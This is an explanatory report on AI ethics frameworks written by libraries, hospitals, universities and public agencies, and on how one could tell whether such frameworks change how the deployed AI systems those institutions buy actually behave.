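# Sector-specific AI ethics frameworks and whether they change how deployed AI behaves

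## What counts as an AI ethics framework, and as a change in behaviour?

An AI ethics framework is a document in which an institution or professional body sets out how people should choose and use artificial intelligence (AI). It may be called principles, guidance, a policy or a code. *Responsible AI* (2026), a paper on how organisations govern AI, reports more than 160 sets of ethical principles from governments, industry bodies and academic institutions.

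Libraries, hospitals, universities, journals and public agencies have written AI ethics frameworks for their own sectors, but they mostly do not build AI. They buy it, often from a company that bought the main component from another company. A hospital can promise its patients fair and transparent AI, but its staff did not train the model (the software that learned from data and produces the answers) and usually cannot retrain it. Whether the promise changes anything depends partly on the hospital's staff and partly on the companies that built and supplied the system.

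### From values to law

Frameworks differ widely in the consequences of ignoring them. Values statements, which list what a profession cares about, are among the weakest. For example, the American Library Association (ALA), the professional body for librarians in the United States, counts privacy, intellectual freedom and the public good among its core values, but a librarian who agrees with all of them still has to work out whether to buy a given product.

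Guidance goes further and recommends actions. The ALA's *Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Libraries*, for example, recommends finding out whether a product's AI features are on by default and whether the product logs searches. The ALA's Council approved the document on June 28, 2026, according to American Libraries' *Council II* (2026). But the ALA cannot make a library follow it, and says its general advice does not replace local policy, legal review or vendor review.

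An employer can enforce an internal policy on its staff. The ALA, for example, recommends that libraries forbid staff to enter borrowing histories into any AI system that the library has not formally approved for that use. Once a library adopts this rule, a librarian who breaks it must answer to a manager. The vendor, the company that sells the product to the institution, is outside that chain of management and has usually signed only the contract. A library that wants to audit the product or end the contract early therefore needs a contract term that gives it the right. Unlike all of these, law binds people whether or not they agreed to it. Examples include the European Union's AI Act and, for school librarians in the United States, federal privacy statutes that protect pupils and children.

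A principle such as "Protect readers' privacy" can appear in nearly the same words as a value, a recommendation, a staff rule, a contract clause or a statute. These differ in enforcement, that is, in whether anyone detects a breach and whether whoever committed it faces a consequence.

### The chain behind a library search assistant

Primo Research Assistant, a search tool for libraries, shows how many parties can stand between a framework and a model. According to Ex Libris' *Getting Started with Primo Research Assistant*, when a student types a question, such as how vitamin D deficiency affects health, a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) turns it into a keyword search. The system runs that search against an index of scholarly records, re-ranks up to 30 of the top results and picks five to send back to the model. The model then writes a short overview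 from their abstracts, with references.

OpenAI is the model developer because it trained the model, GPT-4.1 Mini. Microsoft is the cloud provider and runs the model on Azure behind a content filter, a separate classifier that blocks requests or answers. According to IIT Library's *When AI Shadowbans Research*, the filter blocked searches on topics such as genocide. Clarivate, the parent company of Ex Libris, is the vendor. The library is the deployer, the institution that puts the system to use, and the student is the user.

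OpenAI can retrain or retire the model. Microsoft lets its customers set how strict the filter is but requires approval before they turn any of it off. Clarivate, the vendor, says in *Guardrails for Responsible AI* that it writes the model's system prompt (its standing instructions) and adjusts the filter settings. The library can switch the assistant on or off, reword its labels and disclaimer, and decide whether it keeps search histories, but Ex Libris lists no setting for the model or the filter. The student can do little more than refine the question.

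European law makes similar distinctions. The AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*) defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", unless the use is personal and non-professional. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. OpenAI and Clarivate are both providers, and Clarivate is also a "downstream provider" because it builds another company's model into its product. An earlier wording of the law, which Yesiltuna (2026) compares with the final one, called the deployer the "user". In older commentary that follows this wording, the "user" of the search assistant would be the library, not the student.

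The length of the chain matters because a library's framework binds only the library's own staff. To change the model's answers, the library has to persuade Clarivate, which may then have to persuade Microsoft or OpenAI. The ALA concedes that individual libraries acting alone cannot put enough pressure on vendors, and commits to lobbying vendors and developers directly.

### Four levels at which a framework could have an effect

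People who disagree about whether frameworks "work" often mean different things by the word. One might mean that a document was approved by vote, and another that software now gives better answers. Distinguishing four levels helps avoid this confusion.

| Level | What changes | What it could look like for the search assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | An institution approves a document | The library's board approves a set of AI principles |
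| Procedure | Committees, forms, reviews and training come into being | A committee must review every AI product before purchase |
| Staff conduct | People do something they would not otherwise have done | A librarian tries the assistant on 50 difficult questions and reports the failures to the vendor |
| System | The outputs differ, or the institution withdraws the system | The assistant gives different answers, or the library switches it off |

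Most of what organisations call AI governance belongs to the procedure level. *Responsible AI* reports a common classification of these measures as structural (such as ethics boards and AI officers), procedural (such as impact assessments and audits) and relational (such as training and talks with the people affected). Training is the easiest of these to mistake for a change in conduct. A hospital that puts 400 nurses through a course has a new procedure, but attendance records don't show whether any of the nurses then treat an AI recommendation differently, which would be a change in conduct.

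When a library withdraws an AI assistant, the system's behaviour changes even though the model does not. Readers can no longer get answers from it, which is about as large a change in behaviour as a deployer can make. The ALA lists delay, limited use, non-adoption and removal among the proper outcomes of a review, and describes a considered refusal as an affirmative professional choice. An evaluator who looked only for altered outputs would miss a library that reviewed a product and decided against it.

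### Why one level does not establish the next

The ALA's vote in June 2026 is good evidence that the ALA has a document, but not of how many libraries have since set up a review of the AI products they buy. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, cites several scholars who warn that a company can publish an ethics statement as a substitute for real accountability. The same could happen in a library even without bad faith, because a small library may adopt the principles sincerely and then have nobody free to run the committee.

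Sociologists call it decoupling when organisations keep formal policies separate from their daily work. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell argued that the term covers two different failures. The first is a gap between policy and practice, where a rule exists but people carry on as before, as when a review committee meets every month and approves everything it is given. The second is a gap between means and ends, where people follow the rule but it doesn't achieve its purpose. Bromley and Powell thought the second was more common and more consequential, and that researchers had overlooked it.

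Institutions that buy their AI are highly vulnerable to the gap between means and ends. Suppose the librarian in the table tests the assistant, records the failures, sends them to the vendor and files a copy with the committee. If the vendor changes nothing, the library has complied fully with its own framework, but the assistant still answers students as it did before. The library has also spent staff time on the process, which fits another of Bromley and Powell's observations, that organisations in this condition become more complex internally, reform themselves perpetually and often divert resources from their main work.

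A system's behaviour can also change for reasons unrelated to any framework. Ex Libris warns that the assistant's support for languages other than English may vary between versions of the model, so a new version could alter the answers in every library that uses the product, including those with no AI policy. A library that had adopted AI principles the month before might easily attribute the change to them by mistake.

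"Principle-to-practice gap" is a common term among researchers for the difference between the text of a framework and what people or systems do, though not all of them like it. *Responsible AI* attributes the gap to the conceptual mistake of treating value and responsibility as a trade-off to optimise rather than a tension that organisations have to keep managing. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, argue that people work out what a principle means while dealing with a particular tool and its data, and they object to the idea that principles are finished beforehand and then fail to reach practice. In their account, somebody has to notice a concern, judge it serious, have the standing and resources to act on it, and get the response built into the tool or the rules around it, and the concern can be lost at any of these points. One of their interviewees, who was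 developing a tool to assess the risk of forced labour, wanted to spend time among its intended users but had neither the money nor the mandate.

The criticism that "gap" makes the problem sound like a failed delivery is probably right. The term is still useful as a plain measurement if it isn't treated as an explanation.

### What would show an effect

The UK Government's *Magenta Book* (2026), a manual on evaluation for officials, distinguishes process evaluation from impact evaluation. Process evaluation examines whether people are carrying out a measure as intended and which parts of it are working, while impact evaluation examines what has changed, by how much, and how far the measure is responsible. A survey which finds that most hospitals now have an AI committee can contribute to a process evaluation, but even a very large survey of this kind cannot settle the questions in an impact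 evaluation.

Showing that a framework caused a change in behaviour is the hard part, because it depends on what would have happened without the framework. Evaluators call this the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, so they approximate it, typically with a group that the measure did not reach. Few studies of AI ethics are designed to do this. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, found controlled experiments in only two of 161 papers.

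A hypothetical example shows why the stand-in matters. A medical association publishes a framework under which hospitals should test AI tools on their own patients' data before using them. Some hospitals adopt it and others don't. Two years later, the association counts how many hospitals in each group do this testing.

| Invented figures | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that adopted the framework | 50% | 65% | +15 points |
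| Hospitals that did not | 48% | 60% | +12 points |

The association could truthfully announce that testing rose by 15 percentage points among adopters. But testing rose by 12 points at hospitals that never signed anything. Perhaps vendors had begun to supply test kits, or a scandal had frightened everyone. The sensible calculation subtracts one change from the other:

(65 − 50) − (60 − 48) = 15 − 12 = 3 percentage points

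*Guide to recent advances in difference-in-differences methodology for population health studies* (Sutton, Francetic and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the textbook form of a method called difference-in-differences. On these figures, the association can attribute at most 3 of the 15 points to its framework.

Even the 3-point estimate depends on the parallel trends assumption, which is that without the framework, testing at the adopting hospitals would have risen by the same 12 points as it did elsewhere. Stone, Schuler and colleagues (2025), in *Choosing an analytic approach*, a guide to evaluating the policies of US states, point out that no one can test this directly. Similar trends in earlier years support the assumption but don't prove it. They also stress that adopters choose themselves, so states with many overdose deaths, for instance, may be more likely to pass laws to prevent overdoses.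 In the invented case, the hospitals that signed may have been the ones that were already keen on testing and had just hired data scientists. They would then have reached 65% without the framework, and its true effect would be zero.

The figure of 3 could also be too low. If some of the other hospitals copied the framework without formally adopting it, the framework caused part of their 12 points. Stone and colleagues call this a spillover, and the "at most" in the calculation holds only if there was none. It would be better to form the groups at random, which makes systematic differences between them unlikely, according to the UK Government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation*. An association could approximate this by offering hospitals help with the framework in a random order.

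Even if the 3-point result were reliable, it would still be a finding about staff conduct. A hospital that tests a tool, files the results and installs it unchanged has not altered what the tool does for patients. To measure change in deployed AI, an evaluator would have to test the system with the same questions before and after, or count the products that institutions turned down or removed.

Tools like the library search assistant pose a further difficulty because there may be no unaffected group to compare against. Clarivate runs its academic AI tools on one central platform and rolls out changes to the filter settings across them. If a complaint from one library with a strong framework led the company to change a setting, libraries with no framework would probably get the same change. Comparing the two groups would then show no difference, even though the framework had an effect. The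 evidence would have to come from tracing what the UK Government's *Magenta Book Test and Learn Annex* calls the causal pathway, the step-by-step link between an action and the change expected from it. This means establishing who complained, on what grounds, what the vendor changed and when, and whether it was going to make the change anyway.

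## Who has written these frameworks, and what do they say?

Early counts of AI ethics frameworks covered AI in general. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena collected 84 documents from companies, governments, professional bodies and research institutions for *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019). Transparency appeared in 73 of them, justice and fairness in 68, avoidance of harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84, and the same word often had different meanings in different documents. By 2023 Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues had gathered 200 documents for *Worldwide AI ethics*. The two inventories had different inclusion rules, so the difference between 84 and 200 doesn't measure how fast the number of frameworks grew.

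Counts for single sectors are smaller. *Accountability, Integrity*, a study of public libraries in the United States and Canada, scanned more than 200 library websites and found only 16 AI policies. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* (Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues, 2026) found 19 governance frameworks for health care. Kung's *CARL AI Digest #1*, a bulletin for Canadian research libraries, points to an online observatory that lists the AI policies and guidelines of more than 30 Canadian colleges and universities.

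These figures don't show which sector is ahead. The 16 library policies are rules that libraries wrote for their own staff, while the 19 health frameworks are proposals, mostly in journal articles, for how a hospital or health system might govern AI. A website scan also misses any policy that a library keeps on its intranet.

### Libraries

The ALA's guidance came from a working group of 30 members. Its co-chairs, McAuley and Sanchez (2026), report in *Artificial Intelligence Policy Working Group, Report to Council* that the ALA's Council set up the group at the association's 2025 conference, that group members drafted the sections they preferred, and that the wider membership then had a month to comment before the group took another month to revise. The ALA's list of group members shows affiliations with universities, library systems, a city government and the ALA's own divisions and committees,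 but none with an AI company.

McAuley told American Libraries, in *How ALA's AI Guidance Came Together* (2026), that some members strongly opposed AI and others strongly supported it, and that this mix helped the document succeed. Sanchez said the document neither promotes adoption nor calls for refusal, and McAuley summed it up as "Here's what to consider." The Council's resolution adopts the text "as a guide". When the ALA announced the adoption on July 16, 2026, it also promised online training and assigned a standing committee to propose revisions.

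The guidance is grouped under six values. Five were already ALA core values: public good, intellectual freedom, privacy, sustainability, and diversity, equity, inclusion and access. The working group added labor. To protect intellectual freedom, for example, the ALA wants libraries to keep search routes that AI does not personalise, such as chronological lists, alongside any AI ranking. Under sustainability, it says libraries should require vendors to disclose carbon estimates, energy sources and water use before a purchase. Under labor, it says they should ask about the working conditions of the people who label training data and moderate content, and avoid products whose vendors cannot document ethical practices.

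An appendix to the ALA's document sets out a separate list of six principles that draws on the philosopher Luciano Floridi. It links to *AI4People* (2018), a paper by Floridi and colleagues that took four principles from medical ethics (doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice) and added "explicability", which covers both how a system works and who answers for it. Five of the ALA's principles roughly match these: the common good, no harm, human dignity, equity, and responsibility and explainability. The other is democracy, under which communities should have a say in whether and how their library automates its services.

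The appendix is stricter than the body of the document in places. The body recommends that readers be able to opt out of AI products "when possible", whereas the appendix recommends an opt-out for any AI-enabled service. A library holding a vendor to the ALA's standard would have to choose which version to apply.

#### When a library should say no

The most distinctive part of the ALA's guidance is its treatment of refusal. The ALA considers adoption or limited use appropriate when a library can document a clear benefit to its service and adequate safeguards. It considers refusal or removal appropriate when the available safeguards cannot adequately reduce the risks, including those to jobs and the environment as well as privacy and accuracy. The ALA is stricter about data, advising a library to delay, limit, refuse or discontinue the use of a system if it cannot work out how that system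 collects, stores, shares or deletes data.

Unanswered questions about the search assistant's data are therefore reason enough to hold off, and a librarian who objects does not have to show that it has leaked anybody's searches. But the ALA does not define "adequate", so two libraries could review the same assistant, reach opposite decisions and both follow the guidance.

A library can satisfy several of the guidance's demands on vendors by documenting that the vendor refused. Libraries "will require" vendors to offer an equivalent service without AI or, failing that, will document the limitation and identify alternatives. If a vendor or a university restricts a library's right to audit a system, the library should document the limitation and review whatever evidence it has.

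#### Other library documents

The International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions (IFLA), the worldwide body for libraries, chose a lighter form. *IFLA AI Entry Point for Libraries and AI* (Cox and De Brasdefer, 2025) is a set of questions for librarians to reflect on. Cox and De Brasdefer describe it as a prompt for discussion, not a decision-making tool. The questions may well change a librarian's mind, but they are not rules that anyone can breach. Japan's education ministry, MEXT, lists the risks the document covers in a summary, *IFLA Entry Point to Libraries and AI* (2026). Many of them, such as bias and lack of transparency, are familiar from the general inventories, but the list also includes exaggerated claims about AI, harm to cultural diversity, and the concentration of power in very large companies.

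The Association of Research Libraries (ARL), whose members are large research libraries in the United States and Canada, published seven principles in April 2024. *ARL Publishes "Research Libraries Guiding Principles for Artificial Intelligence"* (Price, 2024) reproduces them in full. One is "no human, no AI", which means that people should take part in critical decisions. In two others, the ARL states that existing US and Canadian law is flexible enough to handle many of the copyright issues AI raises, and that licences should not restrict the scholarly use of digital information. The ARL said it would rely on the principles in its policy advocacy, so they are aimed at lawmakers and publishers as much as at librarians. The principles commit libraries to "advocate for" openness in the AI they license from vendors, which is weaker than making openness a condition of purchase.

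Individual libraries have also written their own documents. For the *Gleeson Library AI Taskforce Final Report*, Lyon, Raver and colleagues at the University of San Francisco reviewed AI activity across the campus in autumn 2025, surveyed library staff and looked at what other Jesuit institutions were doing. They found that no library in the Association of Jesuit Colleges and Universities had published an AI policy or framework, so they wrote their own guiding principles and proposed handing AI planning to individual departments. ZSR Library's *Starting with Values* describes Wake Forest University's approach, which consists of a values statement, eight principles and a practical guide. The guide names areas where the library does not use AI at all, which gives staff a concrete rule to follow.

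#### How far the library documents reach

Few libraries have turned any of this into local rules. Park (2026), in *AI Policy for Public Libraries*, reports a survey of 327 public library workers in spring 2026. Only 9% said their library had an AI policy, 21% said one was in preparation, 53% said there was none, and 17% did not know. The 9% is close to the share in the website scan, which was less than 8% (16 policies among more than 200 sites). The two methods have different weaknesses, so the agreement makes both figures slightly more credible.

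Most of the 29 respondents who had a policy rated it "not at all useful" for evaluating AI tools, educating readers, training staff and thinking through ethics and privacy. Ratings were highest for telling staff which uses of AI were allowed, but even there the usual rating was "slightly useful". The sample is small, and respondents volunteered for a survey about AI policy, so they may be unusually critical. But the findings of *Accountability, Integrity* are compatible with their complaints. All 16 policies it scanned governed use by staff and none governed use by readers, though every one cited at least two library values.

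Library directors seem to consider the ethics of AI much more often than they give instructions on using it. OCLC Research's *What 698 library leaders are telling us about AI* reports a March 2026 survey of directors of academic and public libraries in the United States. In the survey, 87% agreed that they actively consider ethical risks when making decisions about AI, but only 7% said they give clear direction and expectations for its use. In small public libraries, 54% of directors said their institution had never discussed AI in a structured way, while no directors of Association of Research Libraries members said this. About one in eight of the directors OCLC contacted completed the survey, and those with no interest in AI may have been the least likely to reply.

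Even large research libraries report gaps in AI governance. Digital Scholarship's *Tracking the AI Evolution in Research Libraries* (2025) reports that in the ARL's 2025 poll, 28% of respondents said their libraries were actively implementing AI, 53% said they were exploring it, and about nine in ten were somewhat or very positive about generative AI. ARL's *Tracking the AI Evolution in Research Libraries*, covering the January 2026 poll, describes a field "reckoning with governance gaps" and uneven staff readiness after the early enthusiasm had settled. ARL published seven AI principles in 2024, but two years later many of its members still lacked the arrangements for applying such principles.

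### Hospitals

The health frameworks focus more on procedure. Alami and colleagues screened 10,175 records up to March 2026 and kept only self-described frameworks for AI governance in health systems. Of the 19 they found, 17 included ethical principles. The researchers also counted how many of the 19 covered each of six processes.

| Process | Frameworks that include it (of 19) | Share |
|---|---|---|
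| Validation or evaluation of the tool | 18 | 95% |
| Data governance | 17 | 89% |
| Risk assessment and management | 17 | 89% |
| Maintenance and monitoring | 16 | 84% |
| Identifying the need or problem | 14 | 74% |
| Integration into clinical work | 9 | 47% |

Integration here means working out how a new tool will fit into or disrupt what clinicians already do. A tool that predicts sepsis could pass every accuracy test and still be useless if its alert arrives after the doctor has started treatment. More than half of the frameworks leave integration out, including all three that address an international audience.

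The 95% figure for validation is the share of documents that mention it, not the share of hospitals that test their AI, and a mention may not come with much guidance. Fourteen frameworks tell hospitals to identify the problem before they choose a tool, but none gives a method for doing so. Three of the eight frameworks for individual organisations recommend testing a tool by running it on real clinical data while hiding its results from clinicians, so that the hospital can measure errors before they can affect a patient. Others call for validation without specifying how to do it.

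Alami and colleagues also scored each framework from 1 to 7 on implementability, which covers feasibility, barriers, resources and whether the framework could work elsewhere. Seventeen of the 19 scored 3 or less. A low score means the framework included little information on these points, not that a hospital tried it and failed. Still, a hospital manager would usually have to work out alone how many staff the proposed committee would need, or what it would cost.

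The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals in the United States, has gone further towards outside checks. In June 2025 it announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit founded by clinicians, to spread AI guidance to more than 80% of the country's healthcare organisations (Joint Commission, 2025). They issued their first guidance on September 17, 2025, according to Katten's *New Joint Commission Guidance On The Use Of Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare*. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, note that the guidance is not binding and covers subjects including governance, privacy and transparency, data security, reporting of safety events, and assessment of risk and bias. Healthcare Innovation's *Joint Commission, CHAI Publish Guidance on AI Development* quotes a passage saying that policies,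 local validation and monitoring were to be "flexibly interpreted" to suit each organisation.

In June 2026 the Joint Commission added a certification for responsible AI use. The certification is voluntary and builds on the 2025 guidance, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026). Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that CHAI released a set of governance playbooks at about the same time. The playbooks cover topics such as oversight committees, risk assessments and vendor supervision.

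The certification gives hospitals an outside review of what they have done, which the ALA does not offer libraries. But according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026), it assesses whether an organisation has sound governance, and does not evaluate individual AI products or decide which uses are appropriate. In terms of the four levels, it certifies procedure, so a hospital with an excellent committee could be certified even if its sepsis alarm is mediocre.

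### Universities

Universities have produced a lot of material on AI, but much of it is advice. In *AI Policies in U.S. Universities*, McCusker and Michalak compared AI policies and resources at 50 four-year universities, one from each US state, with the ARL's principles. They report that AI resources were widespread but that clarity was significantly lacking. They counted policies, but also library guides, campus events and taskforces, which a university can have without telling anyone what is allowed.

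A presidential working group at the University of California recommended eight ethical principles for AI in the university's own services, according to MeriTalk SLG. It concentrated on areas where AI was most likely to affect individual rights, such as admissions and financial aid, grading, mental health and remote proctoring (software that watches students during exams). The group also proposed that the university apply the principles when it buys AI, set up a council on each campus, assess risks throughout a tool's life and list its AI systems in a public database. The recommendations are broader than rules on whether students may use ChatGPT for an essay, or journals' policies for authors.

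When university leaders say little about AI, libraries often provide guidance instead. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Do Academic Libraries Have a Strategy for AI?* (2025) reports on a survey of academic libraries in which about two-thirds were exploring AI features in vendors' products and about half offered their communities guidance on responsible use in academic work. More than half of the respondents did not know their institution's position on letting AI systems crawl its repository, the online archive of its research.

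### Public agencies

Frameworks for government departments tend to have more force because a central authority can order departments to follow them. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, applies to most federal departments. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda in April 2025, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. Under M-25-21, federal agencies must test "high-impact" AI before deployment, assess its effects and monitor it. They must stop using a system that doesn't meet the requirements unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. Britain made its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for publishing how an algorithmic tool works, mandatory for central government departments as a matter of policy. None of these frameworks is a statute, but all of them bind officials through the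 government's chain of command.

Cities use both law and guidance. New York City's Local Law 35 of 2022 requires city agencies to report each year on the algorithmic tools they use. San José wrote guidelines on generative AI for its employees in 2023 and then started the GovAI Coalition, through which local governments share template policies and a standard fact sheet for vendors to fill in.

### Four documents compared

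The table compares one document from each sector. For hospitals, it covers the Joint Commission's certification and the guidance underlying it.

| | ALA guidance (libraries) | University of California recommendations (universities) | Joint Commission certification (hospitals) | Canada's directive (agencies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Nobody, until a library writes it into local policy | Nobody, until the university adopts it | Hospitals that choose to apply | Most federal departments |
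| What must they do? | Document benefits and safeguards before adopting AI; hold off if data handling is unclear | Apply eight principles when buying and using AI; assess risks | Show that they have governance, safeguards and monitoring | Complete and publish an impact assessment before a system helps to make decisions about people |
| Who checks? | The library itself | Campus councils | The Joint Commission | The Treasury Board, with outside reviewers for systems of greater impact |
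| What follows a breach? | Nothing from the ALA | Nothing from the working group | No certificate | Measures that the Treasury Board chooses under federal financial law |
| What does it ask of vendors? | Answers on logging, storage and subcontractors; estimates of carbon and water use; a version without AI | Products that fit the principles | Nothing directly; hospitals must supervise them | Access to proprietary software for testing and audit |

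The ALA asks the most of vendors, with the longest list of questions, but has the least power over them. A vendor that ignores the list loses only the libraries willing to go without its product. Canada's directive is less demanding, but it requires departments to secure the right to test a vendor's software, and they can write that right into a contract.

The entries on vendors also show what problems each document's writers expected. Librarians worried about records of what people read, and Canada's Treasury Board worried that a department might be unable to explain a decision because a company owned the code.

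### Why do institutions write their own?

These frameworks may be alike largely because institutions watch one another. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations in the same field grow alike because powerful bodies put pressure on them, because they copy others when they are unsure what to do, and because their professionals share training and networks. All three causes are visible in the AI frameworks.

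Copying between frameworks is the easiest kind of influence to document. *Creating Generative AI Policies*, a guide by Hastings that the ALA sells, presents the first AI policies of other libraries and cities to help readers write their own. The University of South Florida Libraries' draft principles endorse the ARL's principles and the ALA's Library Bill of Rights before adding commitments of their own. Lyon and colleagues looked for a model at other Jesuit libraries, found none, and wrote their own text, which those libraries may now copy.

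Professional identity is also a reason to write these frameworks. In Ithaka S+R's *US Library Survey 2025*, 97% of 483 academic library leaders agreed that they uphold core library values when challenged, while fewer than a third said their library's strategies had stayed the same over the previous three years. It is natural for people who see their values as fixed while their circumstances change to write down how those values apply to AI. Sanchez gave a similar reason for building the ALA's guidance on its core values, saying the group opted for "what we already know and value as librarians".

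Libraries, which often have little formal power, may also write these frameworks to gain a say in campus decisions. In the same survey, only 31% of library leaders agreed that they take part in key decisions at campus level. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Legitimate but Not Loved* (2026) argues that where coherent policy from above is missing, the library becomes the place that shapes and tests norms for AI, which gives it a form of influence few other departments have.

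Hospitals feel more pressure from outside. A hospital that depends on the Joint Commission for accreditation has reason to pay attention to the Commission's views on AI even while the AI certification is optional, because the voluntary standard could later become a requirement. Liability adds to the pressure. When a patient sues for negligence, a court may consult professional guidance to decide what a careful hospital would have done, so a hospital that followed a recognised framework can point to that as evidence of care. Yoo and colleagues, who are lawyers, advise developers and hospitals to consider tracking the emerging consensus although the guidance is voluntary. But a hospital that publishes a promise to monitor its AI and then doesn't can give the claimant evidence against it.

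Finally, sectors sometimes write different documents because they want different things. The ALA tells libraries to oppose AI tools that suppress material in ways that undermine intellectual freedom, so a librarian would see the content filter that blocked library searches on genocide as a fault. A hospital that offers a chatbot to patients in distress might want a filter at least as strict. Similarly, publishers who sell to research libraries may want the licence restrictions that the ARL opposes. General principles such as "fairness" or "transparency" would not settle either disagreement.

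### Are they worth the duplication?

People who write frameworks usually defend local versions because institutions differ. The ALA tells libraries to adapt its practices to their own governance, staffing, community needs and level of risk. The first stated purpose of its April 2026 draft was to recommend that libraries develop local guidelines or policies, using the ALA's text as a reference. Park's group is writing a model policy for public libraries only, so that it can fit the text to the conditions they share. OCLC's figures give this argument some support, since a research library whose director uses AI every day and a small-town library that has never discussed it do not need the same document.

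Writing a policy locally may also help people follow it, since staff who have argued over a policy are more likely to know its contents. ZSR Library stresses that its taskforce gathered input from colleagues as it worked. But nobody has compared compliance at libraries that wrote their own policy with compliance at libraries that borrowed one.

One argument against these frameworks is that they repeat one another. Privacy, transparency, fairness and human oversight appear in the general inventories, in the ALA's and ARL's texts and in most of the 19 health frameworks. Alami and colleagues complain that proposals in health care have proliferated but tend to treat ethical, clinical and data issues separately, and that the field has no shared definition of AI governance. Only six of the 19 frameworks defined the term. Brian Anderson, the head of CHAI, told 24x7 that the close alignment between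 his group's playbooks and the Joint Commission's certification would "greatly reduce confusion" (*Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use AI Healthcare Certification*), which implies that hospitals had been confused.

Both sides have a point, because they are mostly talking about different parts of the documents. A fiftieth statement that libraries value privacy adds almost nothing to the first, and much of the work of reviewing vendors is just as repetitive. Unless a contract changes the settings, every library that buys the search assistant will get the same answers about whether it logs queries, where it stores them and which subcontractors see them. Instead of 500 libraries each sending Clarivate the ALA's questions, a consortium could ask once and publish the reply, as the GovAI Coalition's fact sheet allows local governments to do.

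Other things are local. A hospital has to know how a tool performs on its own patients, and a library has to name the person who can approve a product or switch it off. Seattle Public Library's *Library Use of Artificial Intelligence* sets standards for the library's own use of AI, and no national association could write the equivalent for every library. Institutions often leave these parts out, though. When Park asked people whose libraries already had an AI policy what was missing from it, 10 of the 15 who answered chose the process for evaluating or approving new tools.

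## Are the frameworks ethics washing?

If an AI policy doesn't explain how to approve or reject new tools, readers may suspect that it was never meant to block any. Critics accuse an organisation of "ethics washing" when it publishes ethical commitments to gain trust or avoid regulation but doesn't change its conduct. The term comes from "greenwashing", and critics first applied it to technology companies and the European Commission, among others.

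The charge of ethics washing combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others. The first is that organisations publish frameworks to hold off regulation. The second is that the principles are too vague to rule anything out. The third is that talk about ethics draws attention away from questions of power, including whether anybody should build or buy a given system at all.

### Holding off regulation

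In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) argued that ethics had become the easy option for policymakers who could not or would not regulate. He described a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved. In his account, she avoided any responsibility for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis, and blamed the British government. Wagner also criticised the European Commission for planning to base AI ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and asked why it did not simply apply the Charter to digital technology. He argued that voluntary guidelines turned the Charter's rights into "potential" rights that nobody could enforce in court.

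Metzinger (2019), a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was one of the 52 experts who wrote those guidelines. In slides from March of that year, he defined ethics washing as organising ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. By his count, the group had 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, and only four of the 52 were philosophers. He complained that the guidelines no longer contained any non-negotiable "red lines", meaning uses of AI that no benefit could justify. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* includes a similar account from Ursula Pachl, who took part in the discussions. She said the head of Digitaleurope, a lobby association for large technology companies, made sure the term was removed from the text. The lobbyist declined to comment.

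These accounts come from people who lost the argument, but the accounts agree with each other and are fairly good evidence that industry members weakened the text. It is harder to show that the guidelines delayed regulation, because nobody can know whether the EU would have adopted its AI Act earlier than 2024 without them. In extracts that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published as *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines "lukewarm" and "deliberately vague", but also the best in the world on the subject.

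Critics and defenders also disagree about whether motives matter. Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019) reports a dispute over $7.5 million that the Technical University of Munich accepted from Facebook for an AI ethics centre. Metzinger said nobody believed that Facebook was sincere. Christoph Lütge, the head of the centre, replied that "what counts for ethics is the outcome". Lütge had an obvious interest in that answer, but it holds for frameworks, because an organisation's sincerity does not determine whether its framework changes what staff do. Motives still help to predict whether the organisation will keep to its principles, since one that adopted them to calm its critics has less reason to maintain them once the critics move on.

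### Too vague to rule anything out

The best-known version of the second claim compares AI with medicine. By 2019, many AI ethics initiatives had settled on principles close to the four principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt (2019) argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that these initiatives had borrowed the principles without the institutions that make them work.

Doctors and patients share the aim of improving the patient's health, even when they disagree about how to pursue it. Doctors also have a fiduciary duty to act in their patients' interests, whereas AI developers in private companies owe theirs mainly to shareholders. When a developer weighs users' privacy against revenue, there is no equivalent of the patient whose interests come first, and Mittelstadt concluded that ethical decisions become a competition between interests.

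Medicine has also had a long time to work out what its principles require. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, dealt only with professional conduct. Nazi experiments on prisoners led to the Nuremberg Code in 1947, and abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study led to the US National Research Act in 1974 and the Belmont Report in 1978. Ethics committees, licensing boards and accreditation schemes then turned general commitments into working rules. Doctors seldom reason directly from principles such as "autonomy" or "justice" and rely more on hospital policy and earlier cases. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable body of precedent.

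A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, but a software engineer expelled from a professional association can usually keep writing software, because the job rarely requires a licence.

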